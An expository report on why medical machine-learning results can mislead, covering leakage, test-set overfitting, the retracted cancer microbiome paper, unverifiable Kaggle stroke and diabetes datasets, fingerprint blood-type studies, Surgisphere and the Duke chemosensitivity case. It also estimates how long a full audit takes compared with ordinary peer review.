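Teams that build several models should use separate data to choose among them. If they choose by test score instead, the winner's score is partly luck, especially when the test set is small. If 500 of the sepsis team's 10,000 test admissions led to sepsis, an AUC near 0.88 has a standard error of about 0.01. Suppose the team tried sixty equally good models whose scores varied independently. The best score would typically be about 2.3 standard errors above the average, so a reported 0.88 could come from models with a true AUC just under 0.86. The real effect would be smaller, because the scores of models tested on the same patients tend to be correlated. With 400 admissions and 20 cases of sepsis, the standard error is about five times as large, and the same search could produce a reported AUC well above 0.9 from models with a true AUC of 0.86.

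Researchers can overfit a model without intending to. Varoquaux and Cheplygina describe "overfitting by observer", in which a researcher repeatedly adjusts the method after looking at the cross-validated score. Each run is correct by itself, but Skocik and colleagues, whom they cite, showed that repeated adjustment could produce better-than-chance results on random data. Even the final code would not reveal the problem, because it no longer contains the rejected versions. To detect it, an auditor would need a log of every run or data from new patients.

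The AUCs in medical abstracts suggest that many teams select their results in some such way. By July 2022, about 97,000 abstracts in PubMed gave at least one AUC. If teams reported whatever they found, the values should form a smooth curve, but too many fall just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, where some authors start to call a model "acceptable", "excellent" or "outstanding". Authors, not just journals that reject lower scores, probably account for much of this excess, because a similar excess above 0.8 appears in PLOS ONE, which welcomes negative results. The pattern cannot show whether a particular AUC of 0.81 was reported honestly.

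### The cancer microbiome

In March 2020, Nature published *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, by a group under Rob Knight at the University of California San Diego. The researchers searched genetic sequences in The Cancer Genome Atlas for traces of bacteria and viruses. They reported that most major cancers had distinct microbial signatures in the blood as well as in the tumour, which raised the prospect of a blood test for cancer. Most of their machine-learning models were between 95% and 100% accurate.

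In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data and found two errors, either of which they considered fatal.

One error was in the counting of microbes. A sequencing machine produces short fragments of genetic code, called reads, and nearly all the reads from a tumour are human. Knight's group removed the reads that matched the human genome and compared the rest with a database of 59,974 microbial genomes. But in the three cancers that Gihawi and colleagues checked, an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample remained after the first step. Many of the bacterial genomes in the database were unfinished drafts containing stretches of human DNA labelled as bacterial. A leftover human read could therefore match a bacterium, and the database did not include the human genome, which would have been the correct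 match.

The original study counted 327,985 reads of *Streptococcus* in one bladder tumour, but Gihawi and colleagues found only one. They compared every original count of ten or more in the bladder samples with their own and found that 98.5% were at least ten times too high.

The other error was in normalisation, the step that adjusts raw counts for differences between laboratories and batches. Hepandensovirus, a virus of shrimp, was the most important feature in one of the models for adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland. Only one of the study's 17,625 samples contained any reads of this virus, and it contained two. All 79 adrenal cancers had a raw count of zero. After normalisation, 71 of them had the value 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low. A program could identify most of the adrenal cancers from that number alone.

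Gihawi and colleagues then showed that the normalisation alone could produce accurate models. They selected 12,803 tumours and 66 microbes for which every raw count was zero, so no method could tell one tumour from another. They replaced the zeros with the normalised values and ran the original group's code. The models had a median sensitivity of 0.94 and a median specificity of 0.90, and 14 of the 32 had an AUC as good as or better than the published one. The researchers could not say exactly where the normalisation had gone wrong, but they suspected that information about cancer type had entered that step, which would make this an extreme case of preprocessing before the split.

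Nature's reviewers could have noticed that the accuracy was suspiciously high and that some of the microbes made no biological sense. According to The New York Times (2023), bacteria known only from seaweed seemed to be linked to bladder cancer. Gihawi and colleagues did not regard the odd microbes as a fatal flaw, but looked closer because of them. A reviewer with the lists of top-ranked microbes, and enough microbiology to recognise the names, could have questioned them too. The 327,985 false reads and the repeated 3.078874655 were not in the text. Finding the false reads meant going back to the sequences, and finding the repeated value meant comparing the raw and normalised tables, both of which were available. Steven Salzberg, senior author on the reanalysis, told Retraction Watch (*All authors agree to retraction of Nature article*, 2024) that his team saw huge mistakes "almost right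 away" after downloading the data.

Knight's group published a defence in February 2024, arguing that the signatures survived updated methods. Nature had experts review the criticism and the replies, and retracted the paper that June with the agreement of all its authors. It had 610 citations by then. The retraction notice is milder than the reanalysis. It states that some findings were affected and that the corresponding conclusions were no longer supported, whereas Gihawi and colleagues call the near-perfect association "a fiction". Knight later called the retraction warranted but maintained that the main conclusions were true, according to *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* in Becker's Hospital Review. Models that do this well on empty data are no evidence that cancers have microbial signatures, although such signatures may yet be found.

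More than a dozen other studies had used the group's data by the time of the reanalysis. In *Retraction Note*, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin report that they repeated their study of cancer prognosis with an updated method, could not reproduce the results and withdrew the paper. Another journal issued an *Expression of Concern* (2024) about a study of adrenocortical carcinoma whose authors were reanalysing their data. To catch the problem, the reviewers of these later papers would have had to question a dataset published in *Nature*.

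### How common are these errors?

Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 papers documenting errors in machine-learning research. These papers identified 294 affected studies in 17 fields, and all 22 reported leakage. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* gives the latest count, from May 2024, as 648 studies in 30 fields.

These totals don't measure how common pitfalls are, because people tend to write such reviews about fields where they already suspect trouble, and the reviews use different standards. Among those listed under medicine or radiology, the share of studies with pitfalls ranges from 3 of 15 in a 2024 review to 21 of 24 in the preterm-birth reanalysis. However, most of the reviews were based only on the papers, not the code, so Kapoor and Narayanan regard their total as a lower bound.

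The best-known examples come from COVID-19 research. In 2021, Roberts and colleagues reviewed 62 studies of models that used chest images to detect the disease or predict its course. Princeton University's table lists 16 of them as having pitfalls such as a skewed sample or duplicates across the training and test sets. Varoquaux and Cheplygina note that none of the 62 had potential for clinical use, so most must have failed for other reasons. A broader review that included models without images found only 7 of 606 potentially useful. The teams that built these models worked in a hurry with whatever data they could find, so their record is a poor guide to ordinary research in 2026.

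More recent evidence comes mostly from audits of particular datasets. The 2026 audits of pathology slides and brain scans found the same patients, hospitals or images in both the training and test data of collections that many teams share, so one error can affect many papers. In *bioLeak*, Korkmaz (2026) still describes leakage as a recurrent source of optimistic results in biomedical research. This evidence does not show whether the average paper has become better or worse since 2021.

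### What can a careful reader work out?

Some errors can be detected from the published numbers. Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, use the fact that scores from the same test set constrain each other. Suppose the sepsis paper reported a sensitivity of 0.80 (the share of sepsis cases the model flags), a specificity of 0.90 (the share of other patients it correctly leaves unflagged) and an accuracy of 0.85. With 500 sepsis cases among 10,000 admissions, the model would be right about 400 cases and 8,550 other patients, which gives an accuracy of 0.895. Rounding in the sensitivity and specificity could only move this between 0.89 and 0.90, so the three reported scores would be inconsistent.

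The reported 0.85 is therefore impossible for this test set. The model would score exactly 0.85 if half the test patients had sepsis, so a reviewer could reasonably ask whether the team had oversampled before splitting the data.

Fazekas and Kovács offer free software that checks whether 20 common scores are consistent with the described test set. If it finds a contradiction, either the scores or the description of the test set must be wrong. The method doesn't cover the AUC, though, and scores from a model with data leakage can still be consistent.

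Most other clues are less conclusive, and a reviewer has to know what to look for.

| Error | Clue in the manuscript | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting variables before the split | The authors chose predictors using "the full cohort" | Shuffling the outcomes and rerunning the whole program |
| Same patient on both sides | More scans or admissions than patients, with no mention of grouping | Matching patient identifiers across the two sets |
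| Oversampling before the split | A rare disease makes up half of the test set | Tracing each test record to a real patient |
| Predictor from after the outcome | A treatment for the disease among the predictors | Comparing timestamps with the moment of prediction |
| Shortcut | A drain or pen mark in a sample image | Testing on images without the mark |
| Tuning on the test set | No separate data for choosing settings | A log of every run, or new patients |
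| Faulty normalisation | Top-ranked predictors that make no biological sense | Comparing raw and normalised values |

If the manuscript contains signs of a modelling error, a reviewer can ask for a new analysis. Research Information's *Nine ways a paper tells you it won’t reproduce* separates faults that authors can fix by editing, such as a missing definition, from structural faults, such as leakage, which require them to run the study again.

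A reviewer who finds no sign of an error in a manuscript has learned little about whether the model has one. Kapoor and Narayanan examined four political science papers that claimed machine learning was much better than older methods at predicting civil wars. All four had leakage, and none of the errors could be detected from the text. Once the errors were corrected, the newer models did not do substantially better than logistic regression.

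An audit also depends on which materials the auditor gets. An auditor with only the code may find that a team selected its variables too early or split the data by image, but needs the data to find a duplicate patient under two identifiers, a chest drain or a shrimp virus with a count of zero. Korkmaz's software, which checks finished models for several kinds of leakage, also needs both the data and the model. Even with both, an auditor who finds no leakage has checked only how the team used its records, not whether the records are genuine.

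## Can a reviewer tell whether the data are real and suitable?

To judge whether a dataset is genuine, a reviewer needs its provenance, the record of who collected it, from whom, when, where, how and why. The invented sepsis team could easily supply this because its patients were in its own hospital. Many other teams have no contact with the patients in their data. They download a file posted online by a stranger, who may not say where the data came from.

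### The stroke and diabetes datasets

Alexander Gibson, a PhD student at Queensland University of Technology in Australia, was looking for data for his research when he found Kaggle, a Google-owned website where people share datasets and compete to build the best model. It had plenty of health data, but he couldn't find out where some of it came from. He and his colleagues picked two popular datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, and traced how other researchers had used them.

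*Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026) checked the information about each table against nine provenance items from the TRIPOD+AI guideline. Both tables scored zero out of nine, according to QUT (2026). Nobody had recorded when, where, why or how the data were collected, and the researchers could not verify that either table described real patients.

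They found 125 peer-reviewed studies that had built prediction models from the two tables, by authors in 32 countries. Many of these authors wanted doctors to use the results. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reports that 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers made practical recommendations. It also reports that two stroke calculators based on the data were still online.

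Gibson and colleagues found evidence that doctors had used three of the models, and a medical device patent cited another. The evidence of use seems to come from the authors' statements. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports that one team said a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, another said its model had correctly diagnosed a stroke, and a third was introducing its model at a local heart clinic. Authors may exaggerate such claims, and no one has reported harm to a patient.

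Eighty-six review articles also cite the models. The systematic review *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction* lists ten papers that used Kaggle data alongside three that used electronic health records, and treats the mixture as a sign of varied approaches. A doctor who reads only the review would have little reason to suspect that some of the patients might not exist. Adrian Barnett, a statistician at QUT and Gibson's co-author, calls this a "laundering effect".

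By 10 July 2026, journals had retracted seven papers that used the two tables, but well over a hundred others had not been retracted. *Burt! This bloke won’t Kaggle!* (Smut Clyde, 2026) quotes a June notice in which the editors said they no longer had confidence in the results because no one could confirm the provenance and validity of the data. Elsevier and MDPI, which had published 20 of the papers between them, told Retraction Watch in May that they were investigating.

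Some authors have defended their data by pointing out how many others use them. When Gibson and Barnett raised concerns about one paper online, its corresponding author cited 25 other articles based on the same dataset and called it a "commonly accepted resource". The journal retracted the paper in April. In July, researchers justified using the stroke table in a new preprint because more than 100 articles had used it. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* reports that they took this figure from Barnett's work on why the table is unreliable.

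New peer-reviewed papers have appeared too. *Assessing the Impact of Data Source Heterogeneity* (Shaabeth and Lafta, 2026) used the 5,110-record stroke table to study how well stroke models transfer between datasets. Shaabeth and Lafta submitted it two months after Gibson and colleagues posted their findings as a preprint, and the journal accepted it eight days after BMC Medicine published the final version of Gibson and colleagues' paper.

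### Which checks exposed the data?

Gibson told Retraction Watch that anyone doing basic checks would have seen "instantly" that the two tables didn't look like real data. One sign was thousands of duplicate patients. Duplicates are more suspicious the more detail a table holds. If the sepsis team had recorded only sex, age in years and two yes-or-no conditions, only about 640 combinations would be possible (2 × 80 × 2 × 2), and nearly all of the 40,000 admissions would match another one.

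If each admission instead has ten independent blood tests, each with ten equally likely results, there are ten billion possible combinations. The 40,000 admissions form about 800 million pairs, so the chance that even one pair matches on all ten tests is about 8%. Real results cluster around normal values, so a few matches would not be surprising. Thousands would need an explanation, though it could be innocent, such as a program that exported some records twice.

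The tables also had very few missing values. Clinical data usually have gaps because doctors order tests for some patients and not for others, and patients miss appointments. If each of ten tests were missing independently for 5% of patients, only about 60% of the records would be complete (0.95¹⁰). A table can be complete because someone deleted the patients with gaps or filled the gaps in, but then the documentation should describe that step.

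A third check is to count or plot the values in each column. The diabetes table has 100,000 rows, but its blood glucose column has only 18 different values. Laboratories that use the American unit report glucose in whole numbers, so 100,000 real people would have well over a hundred different results. The column therefore can't be an untouched laboratory record, though the patients could still be real, because an uploader could have rounded or grouped the values.

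A reviewer can check photographs with a reverse image search, which finds other places where a picture appears online. Barnett and Gibson tried this on a Kaggle folder called "droopy", which supposedly showed 1,024 different stroke patients. Many of the pictures showed people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis not caused by a stroke. Barnett also recognised Sylvester Stallone, George Clooney and Angelina Jolie, some of them more than once. A paper in Scientific Reports had used this folder to train a model for detecting strokes, and the journal retracted the paper on 29 June 2026.

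The table below gives rough times for someone who is used to handling data and has already downloaded the file.

| Check | Rough time | Could a reviewer do it from the paper alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Following the data link and reading the description | 5 minutes | Yes, if the authors give a link |
| Counting duplicate rows | 5 minutes | No |
| Counting missing values | 5 minutes | Only if the authors report them |
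| Plotting each column | 30 minutes | Partly, if the authors print the distributions |
| Reverse image search | 1 minute per image | Only for images printed in the paper |

The easiest check is to read how a paper describes its data, which needs no programming. *A multi-modal data fusion and real-time monitoring on stroke risk prediction*, a paper in PLOS One, describes the stroke table with a Kaggle link, the number of stroke deaths worldwide and a list of variables such as age and smoking status. Without opening the file, a reviewer could have asked which hospital the patients attended and in which years.

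Other authors did name a source for the data. Two papers mentioned clinics in Bangladesh, while others named the World Health Organization, clinical volunteers or health records from the consultancy McKinsey. These accounts can't all be true, and Barnett thinks most of the authors were "clearly lying". A reviewer with only one of the papers would not see the contradiction, but could still have followed the link and found nothing there to support that paper's account.

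Smut Clyde, a pseudonymous critic of research fraud, found similar problems in papers on diabetic eye disease. Several authors described their Kaggle images as publicly available, although only entrants in a particular competition could get them. A 2022 paper in Brain Sciences printed sample images that came from an article by Saudi eye doctors, not from the collection the authors named. Its authors denied this at first, then issued a correction crediting the article. A reviewer could have searched for those images using only the manuscript.

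### Fingerprints and blood types

A dataset can also pair real measurements with baseless labels. Since 2023, researchers have published more than a dozen papers on models that predict blood type from fingerprints, some reporting accuracy above 90%. Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026) reported that the prints seem to come from a single collection, the Sokoto Coventry Fingerprint Dataset, which contains no blood types.

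Lars Kooijman, an engineer, and Stephanie Summersby, a psychologist, traced the fingerprint images by comparing file hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so identical files have identical hashes even under different names. According to *AI靠指紋測血型研究爆疑雲 逾10篇論文原始資料竟無血型紀錄* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, more than 6,000 images on Kaggle matched the original collection exactly. That collection holds 6,000 prints from 600 people in Africa, each labelled with the person's sex and which hand and finger it came from. Vasile Palade, one of its creators, confirmed that his team had never recorded blood types.

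The labels apparently came from a clustering algorithm, a program that groups items by similarity. Someone seems to have sorted the prints into eight groups this way and then named the groups after the eight common blood types. Some file names still contained the word "Cluster".

This would explain the high accuracy. If one program sorts prints by their appearance, a second program can easily learn to sort new prints the same way. It can do well even on a properly separated test set, because the test labels come from the same sorting. A reviewer who checked only the code and the split might find nothing wrong.

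Kooijman and Summersby had to work out which collection the prints came from before they could compare hashes, and the method fails if someone has resized the images. But a reviewer might have become suspicious without comparing hashes. AB negative is the rarest of the eight blood types, found in about 1% of people or fewer in most populations. If a paper reported several hundred AB-negative prints out of 6,000, the reviewer could have asked where the authors found so many and who had tested the blood.

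One lead author, whose paper appeared in Franklin Open in 2025, has admitted that his team neither took the fingerprints nor tested anyone's blood. *AI Studies Claiming Fingerprints Reveal Blood Type Used Bad Data* (Phelan, 2026) reports his reply that the team used the data "in good faith". Elsevier and the engineering society IEEE are investigating the papers they published, and Kaggle has removed seven of the datasets. A separate study of 224 people with real blood tests found no link between fingerprint patterns and blood type. The study is too small to rule out a weak link, but it does not support an accuracy of 90%.

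### A reviewer who had made the dataset

In August 2026, a small neuroscience journal asked Dorothy Bishop, an emeritus professor of psychology at Oxford, to review a paper. She could tell from the abstract that it used her own data (Retraction Watch, *When open data are misused*, 2026). Four years earlier, she had uploaded brain scans of 50 people doing language tasks to OpenNeuro, a public repository. The manuscript's description of the dataset didn't match what her team had done, and several references didn't support the statements they accompanied. The editor was also suspicious and rejected the paper.

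Bishop expected the authors to try another journal, so she searched for their names. She found two papers from 2026 in the Journal of Neurolinguistics whose authors also reported using scans from OpenNeuro.

Bishop remembered the experiment, but an ordinary reviewer would have had to compare the manuscript with the repository's documentation to find the false description, and might not have known which differences mattered. Editors can't count on finding a reviewer like Bishop, but they could send the paragraph about the data to the dataset's creators and ask whether it is correct. Answering would take the creators far less time than a full review. In the fingerprint case, Palade's answer to one such question showed that the labels had no basis in the original study.

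The makers of a very popular dataset might get more of these requests than they could answer, and some might use them to obstruct rivals. An editor could limit both problems by asking only about facts, such as how many people took part and what the researchers measured. The approach doesn't work for the Kaggle stroke table, because no one knows who made it.

### Records that no reviewer could open

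In the Surgisphere affair of 2020, only the company that supplied the data could check them. That May, The Lancet published an analysis of 96,032 COVID-19 patients, supposedly from 671 hospitals, which linked the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine to a higher risk of death. The World Health Organization suspended part of a trial within days. All the records came from Surgisphere, a small American company whose founder co-wrote the paper.

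Outside researchers soon spotted implausible figures, including more deaths in Australia than the country had recorded by that date. The other three authors commissioned an independent audit. The auditors withdrew after Surgisphere refused to give them the full dataset, citing agreements with its clients. The three authors retracted the paper 13 days after publication, and the New England Journal of Medicine retracted another study based on Surgisphere data the same day.

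The Lancet's new rules that September called for expert reviewers and required more than one author to have accessed and verified the data. If a company and academics worked together on a study, at least one of the authors who verified the data had to be an academic. The journal also began asking reviewers directly whether they had concerns about research integrity.

In 2025, Lancet papers still named the authors who had verified the data, so that rule remained in use after the scandal. It is harder to check whether the rules about reviewers are followed, because readers can't see whom the editors invited.

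The verification rule would probably have stopped the Surgisphere paper, since the academic authors had not seen the raw records. It would be less effective for the Kaggle tables. Two authors could download the stroke table, check that it matched their analysis and truthfully state that they had verified the data, without knowing whether the patients existed. A rule for public datasets would also need to require evidence of where the data came from.

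### Real data that don't fit the question

Real data can still be unsuitable for a particular study. For example, Roberts and colleagues reviewed 62 COVID-19 imaging studies in 2021. In 16 of them, IEEE Spectrum reported, the healthy comparison group came from a set of children's lung images, and the methods sections did not mention this. The patients with COVID-19 were adults, so a model could score well by telling adults from children.

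Those images were real, and the children's lungs may well have been healthy. Counting duplicates or comparing hashes would not have revealed the problem. A reviewer could have caught it by looking up the source of the healthy images or asking for the ages in each group.

Other datasets contain real data with unverified labels. In 2019, a retired engineer collected 2,940 photographs of children from the internet, half of them labeled as autistic, and uploaded them to Kaggle. No one had confirmed the children's diagnoses or asked their families for consent. More than 90 papers and preprints used some version of the collection, according to a count by The Transmitter that Smut Clyde cites. PLOS One retracted two such papers in December 2025.

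Labels in hospital records can mislead more subtly. The sepsis team might take its labels from billing codes, which record what the hospital charged for and can miss patients whose doctors wrote down only "pneumonia". Specialists also redefined sepsis in 2016 to require signs of organ failure. Under the older definition, an infection with a fever and a fast pulse could be enough. If the team's records ran from 2010 to 2020 and it used the diagnoses doctors made at the time, its model would have learned from two different conditions under one name.

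Checking a small sample of records can reveal widespread labelling errors. Suppose a doctor reads the full notes of 20 randomly chosen admissions labelled as sepsis. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the chance that the sample includes at least one wrong label is almost 99% (1 − 0.8²⁰). If 5% are wrong, the chance is 64%. A reviewer can't do this check without the notes, but could ask whether the authors did it and what they found.

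The patients may also differ from those the model is meant for. They may have been sicker, for example. A clinician can judge this from the text if the paper honestly describes the hospital, the dates and the definition of the outcome. Suitability is therefore easier to review than authenticity, because a description alone cannot show that the data are real.

### Who should be responsible for provenance?

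Open data make these checks possible, but someone still has to do them. Reviewers of the Surgisphere papers could not have opened the company's records, but reviewers of most of the 125 stroke and diabetes papers could have downloaded the tables for free. With two reviewers per paper, that would have been about 250 chances to check. Some reviewers may have looked and had a paper rejected, only for another journal to accept it. In a post quoted by The Medical Republic, Graham Walker, a doctor whose company makes clinical decision tools, blamed everyone from the people who built the models to those who wrote the reviews, writing that "each layer assumed the previous one had done the work."

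Gibson and colleagues want journals and repositories to make provenance reporting compulsory. For journals, the strongest argument comes from their own retraction notices, in which editors have already treated a paper as unreliable if no one can say where its data came from. Editors could ask about the source of the data at submission, before sending the paper to reviewers, and they wouldn't need any statistics to see that an answer is missing.

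Compulsory reporting would not stop authors from lying, and several who used the stroke table apparently invented a source. But an editor can check a specific statement, such as the name of a hospital and an ethics approval number, by email. Such a statement also makes it harder for authors to claim later that they acted in good faith.

A more serious objection is that some research doesn't need real patients. Programmers use artificial data to test software and compare algorithms, and a strict rule could block this harmless work. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* takes a reasonable approach. It states that it is unclear whether its 1,000 records are real, partly synthetic or fully synthetic, and treats them only as a benchmark, so readers know not to apply the model to patients. Such a benchmark has limited value, though,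 because the algorithm that does best on synthetic records may just be the one that best recovers the rule used to generate them.

A Kaggle spokesperson similarly told Retraction Watch that synthetic data are "entirely legitimate" on the platform but not meant as primary evidence for medical research. The company relies on users to describe what they upload, and it said that the stroke and diabetes tables didn't break its rules. When Gibson reported the misuse, a representative told him that the company was working on better ways to highlight synthetic data, but that it was unclear what response he wanted.

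Kaggle can't realistically verify every file. It hosts over 550,000 datasets, according to The Medical Republic, and few of its users may be able to judge medical data. *From PhysioNet to foundation models*, a history of data sharing in medicine, notes that many of the most active forum members in one recent biomedical challenge knew little about its subject. Ben Van Calster, a biostatistician who helped develop the provenance guidelines, accepts that repositories can't control how people use data but thinks they should improve their documentation.

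Kaggle could start improving its documentation by making uploaders choose between "real patients", "synthetic" and "unknown origin", and displaying the answer beside the download button. Some uploaders would give a false answer, since Kaggle rewards popular datasets with rankings and badges. But an honest "unknown origin" would warn authors and reviewers, and it would cost the company very little. Other repositories have the same weakness. *The Venus score for the assessment of the quality and trustworthiness*, which proposes a way to rate biomedical datasets, points out that anyone can upload data to Figshare, Zenodo or the University of California Irvine's repository and attach a DOI, the permanent identifier that journals use for articles. A DOI in a manuscript therefore helps a reviewer find the file but isn't evidence that the data are genuine.

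Repositories could also explain why they remove datasets. Kaggle left the "droopy" folder online after Barnett complained that it was scientific nonsense. It took the folder down by July, after the Journal of the Canadian Dental Association complained that some of the photographs were its own. The page now shows only an error message, so a reviewer who follows a link from an older paper can't learn what was wrong with the data. Replacing the folder with a short notice would warn readers and still protect the people in the photographs.

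No one knows how many other medical datasets have these problems. Gibson and Barnett chose their two tables because the data already looked doubtful, so their results are weak evidence about the rest of Kaggle. They are now planning an audit of 100 Kaggle datasets to find out whether the problem is enormous or they were, in Barnett's words, "just unlucky".

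## How long would a full check take, and who has the time?

Counting the duplicate rows in a downloaded table takes five minutes. An audit of the invented sepsis paper would cover the code, the patient records and the trained model as well as the manuscript, and would take weeks.

For comparison, LeBlanc, Barnes and colleagues (2023) surveyed reviewers in the summer of 2021 about how long an ordinary review takes. *Scientific sinkhole* reports a median of four hours for a first review and two hours for a revised paper, based on usable answers from 308 people in 33 countries. The sample may not be typical, because the researchers recruited mostly through social media and 44% of the respondents were in Canada. *A billion-dollar donation*, a 2021 analysis by Aczel and colleagues, lists somewhat higher figures from older surveys: averages of 8.5 hours from 2008 and 6 hours from 2009, and a median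 of 5 hours from 2016. In 2026, *Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes of a scientist-designed peer-review model* reported an average of 3.5 hours for a full review in a new format.

All these figures are reviewers' own estimates, and Aczel and colleagues point out that people tend to overestimate how much they work. The surveys also cover papers of every kind, so a machine-learning paper might take longer. Even so, few reviewers seem to spend more than a working day on a paper.

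### A budget for the sepsis paper

The hours in the table below are assumptions, not measurements. They would apply if the auditor were a data scientist who knows hospital records, the sepsis team cooperated, and its code were 4,000 lines long.

| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Getting access to the records | An ethics course, a data-use agreement and the hospital's security forms | 8 |
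| Rebuilding the software environment | The team recorded which version of each package it used | 6 |
| Reading the code | 4,000 lines at 200 lines an hour | 20 |
| Rebuilding the patient cohort | Selecting the 40,000 admissions again from the hospital's raw tables and dating the start of each sepsis case | 30 |
| Retraining the model | A few runs on an ordinary computer, counting only the auditor's own time | 6 |
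| Testing for leakage | Matching patients across the two sets, checking timestamps and shuffling the outcomes | 14 |
| Checking the labels | A doctor reads the notes of 20 admissions at 15 minutes each | 5 |
| Writing the report | One round of questions to the authors | 6 |
| Total | | 95 |

The audit would take 95 hours, about as long as 24 first reviews. The typical reviewer in LeBlanc's survey spent about 30 hours reviewing in 2020, so one audit would take more than three years of that person's reviewing time.

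The total could easily be wrong by half. Dense code might slow the auditor to 100 lines an hour, which would add 20 hours. Shared code often fails to run at first, and fixing it could take days. AI tools might shorten the reading. A model trained on scans could need days of computing, though the auditor wouldn't have to supervise it. The deadline is a separate problem, because a hospital might take months to approve an outsider's access and a journal typically gives its reviewers two weeks.

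An auditor who finds a fatal error early doesn't need all 95 hours. Once the auditor has the records and code, comparing the patient identifiers in the training and test sets takes less than an hour, and checking when doctors ordered the antibiotics takes an afternoon. If either check shows serious leakage, the auditor can send the paper back before rebuilding anything. A sound paper takes the longest to audit, because the auditor has to finish every step.

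### The Duke chemosensitivity papers

One well-known audit took far longer than 95 hours. In late 2006, Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University published a method for choosing a cancer patient's chemotherapy. They took laboratory cell lines that were sensitive or resistant to a drug, picked the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups, and used those genes to predict whether a patient's tumour would respond. Doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston wanted to use the method and asked the biostatisticians Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes for help.

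The two spent more than 1,500 hours working out what the Duke team had done, according to Coombes (2012) in *The need for publicly verifiable and reproducible data and analyses*. That is about 40 weeks of full-time work for one person. The Duke Chronicle's *Scientists call for experiment reproducibility* reports the same figure. The figure is a round number without a breakdown and covers several linked papers, so the time per paper was lower.

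The errors were simple. Baggerly and Coombes (2009) show in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* that some gene lists were off by one row, so they contained the genes next to the right ones. For several drugs, someone had swapped the labels "sensitive" and "resistant", which could steer patients towards the drug less likely to help them. The test data for doxorubicin had 122 samples, but only 84 were distinct, and some appeared once as sensitive and again as resistant. In a related breast cancer study, the best single-drug predictions had a reported AUC of 0.943. When Baggerly and Coombes rebuilt those predictions as closely as they could, they got 0.348, which is worse than chance.

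Most of the difficulty came from missing documentation. For the drug cisplatin, the Duke paper didn't identify the cell lines behind its list of 45 genes. Baggerly and Coombes guessed the lines from patterns in the data, then changed them one at a time until the Duke software's output matched the published list as closely as possible. After they corrected for the one-row shift, 41 genes matched. The other four were the genes the paper had singled out as biologically interesting, and two of those were not on the type of chip used to produce the data.

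Finding the first problems was quick, though. The timeline in *Forensic Bioinformatics*, a talk by Baggerly (2011), shows that Potti sent data on 16 November 2006 and that the statisticians reported inconsistencies five days later. By April 2007 they had told the Duke team that they didn't think the method worked. Persuading anyone to act took much longer. *The Lancet Oncology* rejected their letter in 2008, commenting that the issue was "a statistical debate with no right or wrong answer". Duke suspended its clinical trials in autumn 2009, restarted them after an internal review, and ended them only in November 2010. The trials enrolled 117 patients, according to *Rigor and Reproducibility* (Baggerly, 2026). The US Office of Research Integrity found fraud in 2015.

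Baggerly calls the case "pathological", and the sepsis audit should not need 1,500 hours if the paper's authors answer questions. But the case suggests that an audit takes less work before publication, when an editor can refuse to publish a paper until its authors explain an inconsistency. After publication, Baggerly and Coombes had to prove that the method was wrong to journals and a university that had reasons to defend it.

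### Rebuilding the MIMIC cohorts

Rebuilding the cohort takes the most time in the sepsis estimate, and there is good evidence that this step is hard. In *Reproducibility in critical care*, Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017) tried to select the same patients as 28 published studies, using the descriptions in the papers. The studies had all predicted which patients would die, using MIMIC, a database of more than 50,000 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital that is free for researchers to use. Because the data came from the same source, a complete description should have led to nearly the same patients.

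The 28 studies contained 38 experiments. In half of them, the rebuilt sample was at least 25% larger or smaller than the published one. In the worst case, the published sample had 10,202 patients and the rebuilt one had 21,969. Seven experiments matched exactly, but these used a ready-made dataset or a random sample of fixed size, so the rest matched less closely than the overall figure suggests. Johnson and colleagues also left out two studies because the studies' selection rules were too complex to reproduce.

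Many papers omitted basic rules, such as the minimum length of stay or how to handle patients readmitted to intensive care. Some studies of death within a year apparently excluded everyone who died in hospital, without reporting it. One of the closer matches (10,066 patients against 10,696) was for a study that its author had also described in a PhD thesis.

Johnson and colleagues didn't contact the original teams, and they used a newer version of the database for some studies, so not every gap is due to a fault in the papers. A mismatch also doesn't prove that a model is bad. But if the sepsis auditor follows the methods section and ends up with 52,000 admissions instead of 40,000, she can't tell whether she or the team made the mistake. She would need the team's selection code to find out, and only 3 of the 28 MIMIC papers had openly available code.

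### Are there enough reviewers?

Editors already have trouble finding people for a four-hour review. Silverchair (2026), the company that owns the submission system ScholarOne, reports that editors now send an average of 4.5 invitations to get one review. The average in 2018 was 2.3, according to American Nurse's *The Writing Mind*. At the current rate, the editor of the sepsis paper would need to send 13 or 14 invitations to find three reviewers, compared with about seven at the 2018 rate.

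NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026) shows the same trend in the share of review invitations accepted, which fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. It also reports that invitations more than doubled. If invitations doubled while the acceptance rate halved, reviewers were agreeing to about as many reviews in total as before. The pool of reviewers grew by 54% between 2018 and 2025, so the average reviewer was probably doing fewer.

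Silverchair has a commercial interest in these findings. Its report attributes the shortage partly to editors inviting the wrong people, and in October 2026 Silverchair's *Prophy Brings Explainable Reviewer Matching to ScholarOne Manuscripts* announced a tool that recommends reviewers inside ScholarOne. That is a reason to treat the company's explanation with caution. There is less reason to doubt its counts, because journals that have studied their own records have found a similar decline.

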